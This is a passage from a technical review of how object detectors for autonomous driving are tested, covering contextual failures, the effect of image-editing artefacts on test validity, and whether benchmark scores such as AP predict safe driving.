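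They also suspect that pooling features over rectangular regions causes interference in two-stage detectors. These detectors divide each candidate region into cells and keep each filter's strongest response in each cell, regardless of which object produced it. If a filter for stripes responds with 0.2 to a cat and 0.9 to the blanket next to it in the same cell, the detector keeps 0.9 and could label the cat a zebra. The cat test does not demonstrate this, because it used YOLOv3, which takes the class from a single cell of its grid and does not pool over regions. The interference in that test must have come from the receptive field.

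An object's surroundings usually help a detector identify it, but they can also mislead the detector. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review of the research, notes that context can help when an object is rotated or partly hidden and its own features are not enough. A detector may therefore learn which objects tend to appear together, and do worse when an object appears among things it is rarely seen with.

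Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested this with a measure of how strongly two classes a and b are associated, normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both. The NPMI ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two classes occur together as often as chance predicts. If 10% of images contain a dog, 5% a frisbee and 2% both, the two occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and the NPMI is log 4 / −log 0.02, or 0.35.

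For each class, the team compared COCO images that showed it alongside typical objects with images that showed it alongside unusual ones. With unusual objects, the AP of Co-DINO, a detection transformer, was 9.5 points lower for a smaller version and about 5.5 points lower for a larger one. The difference for Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector that Mütze and colleagues tested, was 6.3 points. However, the two groups contain different photographs, and those with unusual combinations may also contain smaller or more crowded objects.

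The team therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes with chosen combinations of objects. Unusual combinations lowered the AP of the smaller Co-DINO from 88.2 to 81.9, but that of Grounding DINO only from 93.3 to 90.9. The comparison favoured Grounding DINO, because the team also used it to reject scenes with unintended objects, so scenes that would have caused it to report false detections were less likely to be in the test. People who listed the objects in an early version of the scenes did almost equally well with solitary objects and with combinations that never occur in COCO's training images, so the objects were recognisable even in unusual combinations.

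Zlotnikov and colleagues found that new backgrounds mostly caused detectors to miss objects rather than mislabel them. False detections fell for all five detectors. On the backgrounds least associated with the object, the share of objects that received a well-placed box at any confidence score fell by 22.5%. The average confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. A lower confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

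The type of background also mattered. In the version of the test that kept all the objects in a picture, replacing the background with another photograph increased misses of the object under study by 24% to 72%. Plain-colour backgrounds increased misses across all objects by 43% for Faster R-CNN, but changed them by between −3% and +11% for the other four detectors. For those four, an unsuitable scene seems to do more harm than a plain background, perhaps because its textures interfere with the object's features.

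The pattern also appears, more weakly, in unaltered COCO photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues divided 36,335 objects into five groups by how strongly each object's class was associated with the scene. Detectors missed objects 29% to 66% more often in the least associated group than in the middle one. They also missed objects 8% to 23% more often in the most associated group than in the middle one, so familiar surroundings do not always help. Differences in size and crowding may explain part of these results, as with the photographs in *Stranger Things*.

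Some detectors depend little on the background. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues put seals into 15 generated settings, including offices and city streets, and YOLOv9 stopped detecting them in only 42 of 660 images (6.4%). The study used only images with seals that the detector had already found with a confidence of at least 0.4, which probably excluded the seals whose detection depended most on the background. YOLOv9 stopped detecting seals in 32% of the beach images but in almost none of the office and city images.

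If detectors learn to depend on context, training them on images with misplaced objects should reduce that dependence. Gairola and colleagues retrained the smaller Co-DINO on images with pasted objects that were unlikely to appear alongside the others in the scene. The gap in AP fell from 6.3 to 1.0 points on the artificial scenes, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 on real photographs. The same image generator produced the extra training scenes and the test scenes, so some of the improvement may come from the detector learning the generator's style. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained a YOLO model with about 11,000 edited images and reduced its misses by 9% to 21%, depending on the kind of edit. The retrained models also returned 22% to 36% more boxes, which would have reduced misses by itself, but a small gain in AP suggests that they improved in other ways too.

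### Unusual poses and unknown objects

A car on its roof or a fallen cyclist appears at an angle that is rare in training images. In *ContextShift*, rotating an object increased misses for every detector, by 62% to 147%. AP was lowest when the object was turned by 45 or 90 degrees and partly recovered when it was upside down. At 45 degrees, the bounding boxes may explain some of the loss, because an upright rectangle fits a tilted object less closely. Turning the object by 90 degrees avoids this problem, but AP still fell.

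The editing alone probably does not explain the extra misses. Moving an object also required cutting it out and filling the hole, but increased misses by only 16% on average, compared with 94% for rotation. However, the test does not reproduce real accidents, because it rotated a flat cut-out, whereas a real car on its side would expose its roof or underside to the camera.

A detector may miss an object of an unknown class or label it as a known one. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used a diffusion model to replace seals with boats. The boat was convincing in 20 images, and YOLOv9 labelled it a seal in ten of those. Open-vocabulary detectors can search for unknown objects with a general prompt, but Mütze and colleagues found that the number they miss depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

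Lidar detectors make similar mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) trained PointPillars to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI scans. PointPillars divides the scan into vertical columns, summarises the points in each column, and processes the resulting grid with a convolutional network. In recorded scans, the trained detector classified a bike rack as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74.

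The team then inserted other unknown objects into the scans, some from the driving simulator Carla and others from real scans, including diggers and scooters from the Waymo dataset. The program placed each object at its original distance from the scanner, in a random direction, and did not remove the points behind it. It accepted an object only if PointPillars gave it a known class with a confidence above 0.3 and the detections of the other objects did not change. The study therefore shows that these mistakes occur with many kinds of object, but not how often they occur or whether inserted objects affect the detection of their neighbours.

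Huang and colleagues wanted these examples for testing methods that warn of unknown objects. The simplest method uses the detector's own confidence in the class. Given one known and one unknown object at random, it assigned the higher confidence to the known one about 90% of the time. A statistical model of the features of known objects did equally well overall. It did better than the detector's confidence on the roadside objects that PointPillars had mistaken for pedestrians in recorded scans (92% versus 83%), but worse on objects that KITTI's labels mark to be ignored in testing (86% versus 96%). A warning method that works well on one collection of inserted objects may therefore miss many unknown objects of another kind.

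## Is an error on an edited image a real weakness?

Suppose a detector finds a pasted car in the middle of a road but misses the same car at the far left. The detector may be bad at finding cars there, or the editing may have caused the miss. The pasted car may have a hard edge, light from the wrong side or no shadow, unlike any car in the detector's training images. If one of these flaws caused the miss, the detector would find a real car in the same place.

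Comparing a detector's errors across positions does not show whether they are real weaknesses, because the editing artefacts also change with position. For example, a cut-out of a car's rear looks less realistic the further it is to the side. A map of the missed objects may therefore show only where the editing is worst.

Editing can also make an object too easy to find. An inserted car may have an unusually clean outline, or return every laser beam that reaches it. If the detector finds the car everywhere, the tester may wrongly conclude that it has no blind spot. This mistake is harder to notice than a false alarm because there is no failing image in which the tester could see that the car looks wrong.

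### Controls for the effect of the editing

The most direct control is to replace a real object with a copy of itself. The tester removes a car from a recording and inserts a copy with the same position, size and heading, using the same method as in the main test. If the detector finds the original but misses the copy, the editing caused the miss. This control works only where the recording already has a car, but testers mostly insert cars where there are none, so a result from the driving lane may not hold for a car inserted on the verge.

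The plain patch described earlier can be inserted elsewhere in the picture to test whether any edit at all would make the detector miss an existing car, but this test does not show why the detector misses the inserted car.

The tester can also repeat the placement with a different insertion method. For example, a pasted photograph has real paint but the wrong viewpoint, while a model rendered from the right viewpoint has simplified paint. If the detector misses both at the far left and finds both in the middle, the position is a more likely cause than the insertion method. This comparison works only if the two methods don't share the suspected fault. If neither adds a shadow, the missing shadow could still be the cause.

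The strongest control is to park a real car in the same place and photograph it with the same camera. A tester can check only a few placements this way because it takes time and a closed road, and the weather will differ from the original recording. The sample should include placements where the detector succeeded as well as those where it failed. Otherwise, the test will miss cases where the detector finds the inserted car but not the real one. Some failures will also have been borderline detections, which may succeed on a second attempt regardless of the editing quality.

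### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A tester selects 200 real cars at each of three positions and replaces each with a copy of itself.

| Position | Real cars missed | Copies missed | Effect of the editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane, 20 m ahead | 4% | 10% | +6 points |
| Far left, 20 m ahead | 18% | 30% | +12 points |
| Same lane, 60 m ahead | 35% | 22% | −13 points |

Each row compares the same cars at the same positions, so the difference within a row comes from the editing. The effect of position is the difference between rows in the column for real cars. Their miss rate is 14 points higher at the far left than in the lane, with a margin of error of about 6 points for samples of this size. For copies, the difference is 20 points. At 60 m the editing hides most of the weakness, because distance adds 31 points for real cars but only 12 for copies.

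The effect of the editing depends on the position, so a tester cannot correct for it by measuring it once and subtracting the same amount everywhere. Subtracting the 6 points measured in the lane at 20 m would give 24% for the far left, which is still too high, and 16% for 60 m, which is less than half the true rate.

The percentages also conceal which cars the detector missed. The 200 cars at the far left might divide as follows:

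| | Copy found | Copy missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real car found | 132 | 32 |
| Real car missed | 8 | 28 |

The detector missed 60 copies, and in 28 of these cases it also missed the real car. Slightly less than half of the errors on edited images were therefore real errors. In eight other cases, the detector found the copy but missed the real car.

### What happened when researchers replaced real objects

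Buburuzan and colleagues used MObI, their inpainting method for camera and lidar data, to replace one car or pedestrian in each frame, 372 in total, without changing its position. The frames came from nuScenes, a public dataset of city drives. MObI worked from a reference photograph of the same object at a different moment, so it usually had to redraw the object from a new angle. The team then ran BEVFusion, an off-the-shelf camera and lidar detector that had not been trained on edited scenes.

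| | Original objects | Reinserted objects |
|---|---|---|
| AP for all cars in the frames | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| AP for all pedestrians in the frames | 87.3% | 86.3% |
| Average position error, cars | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Average position error, pedestrians | 0.10 m | 0.14 m |
| Average heading error, cars | 1° | 9° |
| Average heading error, pedestrians | 26° | 43° |

The AP scores hardly changed, but they cover every object in each frame, and only one of those objects was new. If a tenth of the cars were copies, BEVFusion could miss about 7% of the copies and lose only 0.7 points of recall. The position and heading errors cover only the copies that BEVFusion found, so they don't give the share it missed either. BEVFusion's confidence was slightly lower for the copies it found than for the originals, so the editing seems to have made these objects a little harder to detect.

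The larger position error could cause false alarms under a strict scoring rule. If a box 1.8 m wide is 0.3 m too far to one side, its IoU with the true box, seen from above, is 1.5/2.1, or 0.71. A small error in heading would push it below KITTI's 0.7 threshold for cars. The error may come from the edit rather than the detector, since MObI may have drawn the car slightly outside the box it was given.

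The result also applies only to easy objects, because the team selected them using the same limits on size, visibility and lidar points that it used for MObI's training data. MObI might affect distant or half-hidden cars differently.

In *LiDAR-EDIT*, Ho, Thach and Zhu (2024) found that inserted cars can be easier to detect than real ones. They removed the cars from nuScenes validation scans and used a generative network to fill in the background the cars had hidden. They then inserted different cars at the same positions and headings. The new cars came from a library of scanned cars whose unseen sides another network had completed. The team ran VoxelNeXt, a lidar detector trained on unaltered nuScenes scans, on the original and edited versions of the 6,019 scans.

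| | Unaltered scans | Edited scans |
|---|---|---|
| AP for cars | 67.2% | 78.5% |
| mAP for other classes | 32.6% | 29.0% |
| mAP for all classes | 36.1% | 34.0% |

AP for cars was 11.3 points higher on the edited scans. Ho and colleagues suggest that the inserted cars may be too simple because their method does not model lost returns, so the cars lack the gaps found in real scans. The choice of cars may also explain part of the difference, since the inserted cars were not copies of the ones they replaced.

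For other classes, mAP fell, mostly because the detector reported more false detections in the generated background. Better detection of cars partly offset this drop, so mAP for all classes fell by only 2.1 points. A tester who looked only at that score might conclude that the edited scans were a close substitute for real ones, even though cars had become much easier to detect and the background caused more false detections.

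Ho and colleagues also removed objects without inserting new ones. VoxelNeXt still reported 2.6 objects per scan, which the team attributes to false detections. To find out how many of these the editing caused, a tester would need the number of false detections in the original scans.

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, removed an object from a photograph and had a network redraw it with the same outline. They then changed its colours and textures in ten steps, each chosen to increase YOLOv3's error. The picture before the first step serves as a similar control, because it contains only a reconstruction of the original object. In the three sequences they show, YOLOv3 recognised the reconstructions with at least as much confidence as the originals. The reconstructed bird scored 0.91 against 0.89 for the original,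 the dog 0.93 against 0.82, and the ball 1.0 in both versions. By the last step, YOLOv3 labelled the bird a dog and the dog a cake, and no longer found the ball. Redrawing the object did not cause these errors by itself, although the later steps may have introduced new artefacts.

### A single wrong value in a lidar scan

An artefact can greatly affect a detector without changing an object's shape. In *GAN-based LiDAR Intensity Simulation* (2023), Marcus, Gabel and colleagues trained the lidar detector Voxel R-CNN on real KITTI scans and ran it on artificial ones. They made the artificial scans from Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-drawn scenes modelled on KITTI drives, by converting each pixel's distance into a lidar point. Detection performance collapsed when every point had an intensity of 1, as in the usual conversion, although they give no figure. They explain that the detector treated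 every point as retroreflective, like the surface of a road sign.

They therefore set the intensity to 0. The same detector then reached an AP of 88.8% on the artificial scans at the "moderate" difficulty level, compared with 82.9% on real scans. The artificial "moderate" group also included the easiest cars, which KITTI counts separately, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, replacing the wrong intensity values was enough to bring the detector's collapsed score to a level similar to that on real scans.

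These scenes were entirely artificial, but the same problem could affect inserted objects. A program that adds a car by ray casting must assign an intensity to every new point. If the intensity is wrong, the detector may miss the car at every position, even though the points have the right shape and spacing. A tester who plots only the points' positions would not notice the error.

Marcus and colleagues also trained a network to predict intensities from camera images and other data, and removed points with a predicted intensity of 0. They trained Voxel R-CNN on artificial scans with and without this step and tested it on real KITTI scans. Removing the points raised AP for "moderate" cars from 68.5% to 75.5% at an IoU limit of 0.5, presumably because similar points are missing from real scans. Training on real scans gave 94.8%, so the artificial scans still differed greatly from real ones,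 including in the scenes themselves.

### Why realism scores do not settle the question

Researchers often report how realistic their edited images are. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced earlier, which compares the features of real and edited images:

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula compares two collections of images, so it doesn't give a score for a single image.

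In a simplified example with one feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. Method A shifts it by 0.5 in every edited image, which gives a distance of 0.25. Method B leaves 98% of the images unchanged but shifts the other 2% by 5. The average is then 0.1 and the standard deviation 1.22, so the distance is only 0.06. Method B has the better score, although it ruins one image in fifty. If the ruined images all show cars at the far left, they will look like a blind spot in the detector. A guided search makes this worse because it is designed to find images on which the detector fails.

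Different measures can also rank the same methods differently. Buburuzan and colleagues used FID and LPIPS to compare MObI with Paint-by-Example, an earlier inpainting method that receives no 3D box. LPIPS compares each edited patch with the original using a neural network's features. Lower is better for both measures. When the methods reinserted objects, Paint-by-Example had a better FID than a low-resolution version of MObI (7.46 compared with 7.74) but a worse LPIPS (0.133 compared with 0.119). An inserted car can look plausible but differ from the original, for example by facing another way.

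The amount of editing also affects the score. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, images from MultiTest had an FID of 86.9, while those from a combination of two single-sensor tools had a better FID of 65.6. But MultiTest could insert several cars per image, while the combined tools added only one. When MultiTest also inserted only one car, its FID was 62.5. The combined tools also almost never put the car in the same place in the image and the lidar scan, a serious fault that an image score does not measure.

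In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) measured the naturalness of MetaOD's images by comparing the directions of edges in each edited image with those in its original. The edge directions agreed by 98% to 99%, compared with less than 50% for two random photographs. But most of an edited image is identical to its original, so the agreement would be high even if the inserted object looked fake.

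Human observers can check whether an edited object is still recognisable, which matters because an error is hardly the detector's fault if people can't recognise the object either. Shetty and colleagues showed observers 250 real and 250 edited objects and asked whether the label was correct. Three people judged each object, and the majority accepted the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the edited ones. *ReactBench-AD* also checks that its inserted objects are recognisable. But a recognisable object can still contain artefacts that affect a network.

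The observers also rated how typical each object looked, from 1 to 5. Most real objects scored 4 or 5, while the edited ones scored between 2 and 3. YOLOv3 was correct on more than 70% of the real objects rated 5, but on only 35% to 40% of those rated 1 to 3. Some errors on edited objects may therefore reflect a real difficulty with unusual appearances. The ratings do not separate this difficulty from the effect of artefacts, because people may give an object a low rating either for an unusual appearance or for artefacts.

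People can also overlook changes that matter to a network. Shetty and colleagues compared their edits with a standard attack that changes the pixels inside one object's box by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a change that is hard to see. The attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 81.2% to 58.7%, while their own visible edits to one object's appearance and position reduced it to 59.5%. An image could therefore pass a visual inspection and still contain a pattern that causes the detector to fail. Ordinary editing doesn't search for such patterns, so its traces should do less harm, but human ratings can't show how much less.

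Gao and colleagues asked sixteen people to rank the output of four editing methods by naturalness. Such a ranking can identify which method's output looks most natural to people, but it doesn't show whether a detector would respond to that method's cars as it does to real ones.

### Retraining as evidence

Retraining is another, less direct way to check. The tester takes the edited images that caused errors, adds them to the training set, retrains the detector and measures whether it has improved. If it does better on unaltered images, the weakness was probably real, because what the detector learned from inserted objects also applies to real ones. If it improves only on edited images, it may have learned an artefact of the editing. For example, if every inserted car has the same hard outline, the detector can learn to find cars by that outline and remain just as weak on real cars.

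Better results on unaltered images can have other causes too. The detector may have needed more training, or it may have benefited from more varied images, whether or not they had caused errors. The tester therefore needs two more detectors trained for the same length of time, one on only the original images and the other on the originals plus edited images that were not selected for causing errors.

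The studies differ most in the images they used for the final test:

| Study | Added training data | Final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Generated scenes from MultiTest | Other generated scenes | AP up 24% on average |
| Wang and Su | Edited road images that caused errors | 100 unaltered road images | mAP 10.5, compared with 9.3 without them |
| Shetty and colleagues | Redrawn objects that caused errors | Unaltered images from several datasets | Usually a gain of up to 2 points |
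| Ho and colleagues | Edited lidar scans, not selected for errors | Unaltered nuScenes scans | mAP up 0.7 points, AP for cars unchanged |

MultiTest's gain of 24% is the largest, but it is the weakest evidence that the errors were real. For each of five systems, Gao and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes, added 200 to the KITTI training set, retrained the system for 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and tested it on the other 800. The test scenes came from the same program as the added training scenes, with the same library of car models and simulated sensors. The systems may have become better at detecting cars in unusual places, or at detecting the cars MultiTest inserts. A test on unaltered KITTI images would help to distinguish the two.

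*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, the 2018 paper by Dreossi and colleagues on error tables, has the same limitation because its test images were also generated. Such tests can be misleading. Gairola and colleagues' retraining almost closed the gap between usual and unusual combinations of objects in generated scenes, but hardly changed it in real photographs.

Wang and Su's experiment with MetaOD used unaltered test images and had both comparison detectors. They first trained SSD MobileNet, a small one-stage detector, on 900 images from Berkeley DeepDrive, a collection of US driving images. They then continued the training for 10,000 steps in three ways:

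| Training images in the last 10,000 steps | mAP on unaltered images |
|---|---|
| The original 900 | 9.3 |
| The original 900 and 900 edited images that caused errors | 10.5 |
| The original 900 and 900 edited images not selected for errors | 8.6 |

The same program made both sets of edited images, so editing alone cannot explain why one set helped and the other did not. This suggests that the errors were related to real images in some way. But with only 100 test images, the difference may be due to chance. If one of the ten classes has only five objects in the test set, finding one more of them can raise that class's AP by about 20 points and the mAP by about 2, which is more than the reported gain.

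The labels in this experiment were also incomplete, because Wang and Su reused those of the original images, which had no boxes for the inserted objects. Training therefore penalized the detector for reporting these objects, even when they looked like real cars. This might teach it to ignore some real cars, but it would not teach it to find cars by their pasted edges. The missing boxes may be one reason the unselected images lowered the score, though Wang and Su suggest overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely.

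Shetty and colleagues ran a larger test on everyday photographs. They retrained the last layers of YOLOv3 and tested it on unaltered images from COCO, the older Pascal VOC, and UnRel, which shows objects in unusual situations. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Images used for retraining | COCO | Pascal VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| With unrestricted edits | 45.8 | 65.3 | 37.9 |
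| With restricted edits | 46.5 | 67.1 | 39.2 |
| With restricted edits to two objects per image | 46.9 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
| The same, repeated for four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| With objects swapped between images, not aimed at errors | 46.7 | 67.5 | 39.8 |

The restricted edits could only mix the appearances of real objects of the same class. The unrestricted edits had no such limit and often looked unrealistic. Both kinds caused errors, but training on the restricted edits improved the detector's performance on unaltered images, while training on the unrestricted ones made it worse. An image that fools a detector is therefore not necessarily useful for correcting it.

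The last row shows results for an earlier method that swaps similar objects between photographs without looking for the detector's errors. These results are almost the same as those for one round of edits to two objects, so much of the gain may come from greater variety rather than from correcting the errors the search found. Four rounds of editing gave better results, especially on UnRel, but also involved more training.

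The team repeated the experiment with BDD100k, the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset, and also tested the detectors on D2-City, a set of driving images from Chinese cities. At first, the program edited images so that the detector either missed an object or misclassified it. Changing the class often required drastic edits, because BDD100k has only ten well-separated classes. Training on these images changed the mAP by only 0.1 points on either dataset. The edits looked more realistic when they were designed only to make the detector miss the object. Training on those images raised the mAP from 50.7 to 51.4 on BDD100k and from 34.7 to 35.1 on D2-City. These gains are small, but they were measured on unaltered images, and the D2-City images came from a different country than the training images.

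Ho and colleagues used altered scans to train a detector, not to look for errors. They moved cars by up to 2.5 m, turned them by up to 45 degrees, and trained VoxelNeXt on the resulting scans for 15 epochs before training it on real scans for 40. A comparison detector had only the 40 epochs on real scans. On unaltered scans, AP for cars was 67.2% for both detectors, so training on thousands of rearranged cars brought no measurable benefit for real cars, perhaps because the inserted cars were too easy. For the other classes, mAP rose from 32.6% to 33.4%. The team attributes this gain to fewer false detections, and some of it may come from the longer training.

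A weakness may be real even if retraining does not improve the detector's test results. If only one real car in 200 stands in the detector's weak region, eliminating every miss there would raise overall recall by at most half a percentage point. A change that small is easy to miss on general test sets such as COCO and nuScenes. A more sensitive check would compare how many cars the detector misses in new photographs of real cars in the weak region, before and after retraining.

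## Do scores on unaltered images predict detection on the road?

Unaltered images contain no editing artefacts, so a detector's score on them is easier to interpret than its score on edited images. But a high score implies safe driving only if the detector works as well on the vehicle's own images as on the test images, its single-frame results combine into a consistent record of each object over time, and the rest of the system uses that record to drive safely.

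### From test images to a vehicle's own cameras

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, took published detectors trained on nuScenes and ran them on vehicles with different cameras. On a vehicle with five cameras, StreamPETR reached a vehicle mAP of only 4.1%, even with the correct calibration. Another detector showed a similar loss in earlier results that the paper cites, scoring 55.2% on Waymo's images after training on Waymo data but 4.0% after training on nuScenes.

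StreamPETR could still recognise cars. The new cameras had a wider view, sat 20 to 30 cm higher and delivered ten frames a second, while the detector was trained on frames half a second apart. The team re-rendered the images to match the original cameras, corrected for the height, and restored the half-second interval in the detector's memory of earlier frames. Without retraining, its mAP rose to 42.0%. A detector's benchmark score with one set of cameras may therefore not carry over to another.

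### From single frames to tracked objects

A tracker can bridge isolated misses, but not the long runs of misses that a blind spot causes. It can also make a detector's errors worse. In the simulated drives in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), the planner received an object only after it had been tracked for four consecutive frames. This kind of rule removes brief false detections but delays real objects. If a detector found a pedestrian in three frames and missed every fourth, its recall would be 75%, but a rule requiring four consecutive detections would never pass the pedestrian to the planner.

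Small position errors can produce false speeds. A 5 cm shift in a parked car's box would hardly change AP, but if it happens between frames 0.1 seconds apart, the car seems to move at 0.5 m/s. Over half a second, the same shift gives only 0.1 m/s. Zhu and colleagues found this effect in another detector, Sparse4D, which gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 m/s at ten frames a second. Updating its memory every half second removed the false motion.

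Changes in how a detector classifies an object can be more dangerous. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was travelling at about 43 mph and was more than 100 m away. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

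Each time the class changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and often predicted that vehicles and bicycles would stay in their lane, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of it. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² could have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph.

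The detector would have received credit for finding the pedestrian in a test that ignored class names. Scoring each class separately would have revealed the wrong labels, but not the loss of her earlier positions, which happened after detection. The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

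### How other sensors and maps change the result

A second sensor can make up for a detector's error by finding what the first one missed. If a camera and a lidar each missed 5% of objects independently, they would both miss the same object only 0.25% of the time. But rain, dirt and dark paint can affect both at once. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes a rainy day when a black car returned almost no lidar points while a white car beside it looked normal. A camera may also have trouble with a black car in poor light.

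A network that combines sensors can depend too heavily on one of them. The same study added simulated faults to nuScenes and Waymo data and found that most detectors combining camera and lidar data failed when the lidar input was disturbed, even with intact camera images. It applied the faults far more often than they would occur on the road, so the results don't show how often the detectors would fail there.

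Using a map can also either correct a detector's errors or add new ones. The system can use the map to discard a detection of a car inside a building, but if the map is slightly misaligned with the sensors, the same check could discard a real pedestrian at the kerb.

### Why AP is a weak guide to safe driving

AP gives a missed car 50 m away in a car park the same weight as a missed car stopped directly ahead. Suppose a test set contains 100 cars, of which ten are 10 m ahead in the vehicle's lane and ninety are parked 50 m away. Detector C misses ten of the parked cars, and Detector D misses all ten cars directly ahead. Each finds the other 90 cars and makes no false detections, so both have an AP of 90%.

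Weighting each car by the inverse of its distance gives the two detectors different scores. The near cars then have a total weight of 10/10 = 1, and the parked cars 90/50 = 1.8. Detector C finds 93% of the weight and Detector D finds 64%. Near obstacles may be an even smaller share of the objects in a real test set, so missing them would have little effect on AP.

Even a real improvement in detection may not improve the vehicle's decisions. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) ran the convolutional detector YOLOv8s on nuScenes images at widths of 320 and 640 pixels. They passed the detected boxes to a controller that could maintain speed, slow down or brake hard, and scored each choice against the true objects. The higher resolution changed the score in only 2,893 of 34,149 frames, and in 47% of those it made the decision worse.

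In one frame, the detector missed a bus at a resolution of 320 pixels but found it at 640. The bus was outside the vehicle's path, but its estimated position was inside it, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. AP for boxes in the image would still have been higher at 640 pixels.

On KITTI, the higher resolution cut total braking error by 52%, so better detection can greatly reduce that error. On nuScenes, it cut the error by about 1%, with a 95% interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. Almost any change of detector makes braking worse on some frames. When Cong and Luong swapped detectors with nearly equal recall, 45% to 52% of the affected braking decisions became worse.

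### Weighting errors by their effect on the planned path

Distance is only a rough measure of importance. A car 15 m behind may matter less than a faster one 40 m ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, therefore used a planning network to decide how much each error matters. The network receives a map and the objects' boxes from the last two seconds, and predicts where the vehicle is likely to be at several moments over the next four seconds. The tester runs it once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, then compares the predictions:

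PKL = Σ_t Σ_x p_t(x) × log[p_t(x) / q_t(x)]

Here p_t(x) is the predicted probability that the vehicle will be in grid cell x at time t, given the true boxes, and q_t(x) is the probability given the detector's boxes. PKL (planning KL-divergence) is zero if the two predictions are the same and grows as they diverge.

Suppose the planner, given the true boxes, assigns a 90% chance to driving on and a 10% chance to stopping, for a single moment and two cells. A false detection directly ahead changes these to 20% and 80%. The PKL is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. A false detection in a car park that changes the chances only to 88% and 12% gives a PKL of about 0.002.

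Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles at a time from nuScenes scenes. PKL rose more when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed roughly the same. NDS combines mAP with errors in the position, size, heading and speed of detected objects. For 75 scenes on which the two metrics disagreed, the team also asked people online which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. Some participants' comments suggested they had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured perceived danger rather than the outcome of a drive.

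PKL also depends on the planner. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, notes that errors in the planning network can distort the score. Philion and colleagues' planner put the vehicle an average of 1.27 m from where it actually went. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) adds that without a route, the planner may be unable to predict whether the vehicle will turn left or right at a junction. It also found that PKL and mAP agreed overall but could differ under particular conditions. For the detector MEGVII, mAP was 49% when the vehicle stood still and 51% when it moved very slowly, but PKL was ten times as high when it moved.

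Later metrics try to define dangerous errors more directly:

- *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how perception errors change the value that a planner assigns to its possible actions. In one example, they turned gentle braking into an abrupt stop, and the study also found serious errors that PKL missed.
- *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that affect the planned motion. It treats a box as unsafe if its nearest surface is too far beyond the real one, because the vehicle would then think it had more room than it does.
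- *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses formal rules for safe distances to identify objects that could be involved in a collision, and penalises a detector for missing them. Its score does not guarantee a safe vehicle, because prediction and planning can still fail.

### Comparing offline scores with driving

The early comparisons tested steering networks, like those in DeepTest. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional steering networks and tested them in Carla, with 25 trips per evaluation. Steering error on recordings was only weakly related to driving quality, and two networks with the same average error could drive very differently. Errors to the left and right may cancel out, but a small error always in the same direction takes the vehicle off the road.

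*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested steering networks from the Udacity competition in the simulator PreScan. A drive failed if the vehicle strayed 1.5 m or more from the centre of its lane. Large steering errors on recorded sequences always led to severe failures, but many failures occurred without any large error because small errors accumulated. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with its heading one degree off drifts 17 cm a second and reaches the 1.5 m limit in about nine seconds. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) confirmed both findings in a longer study. Schreier and colleagues mention a later replication with better methods that found a closer relation between offline and online results.

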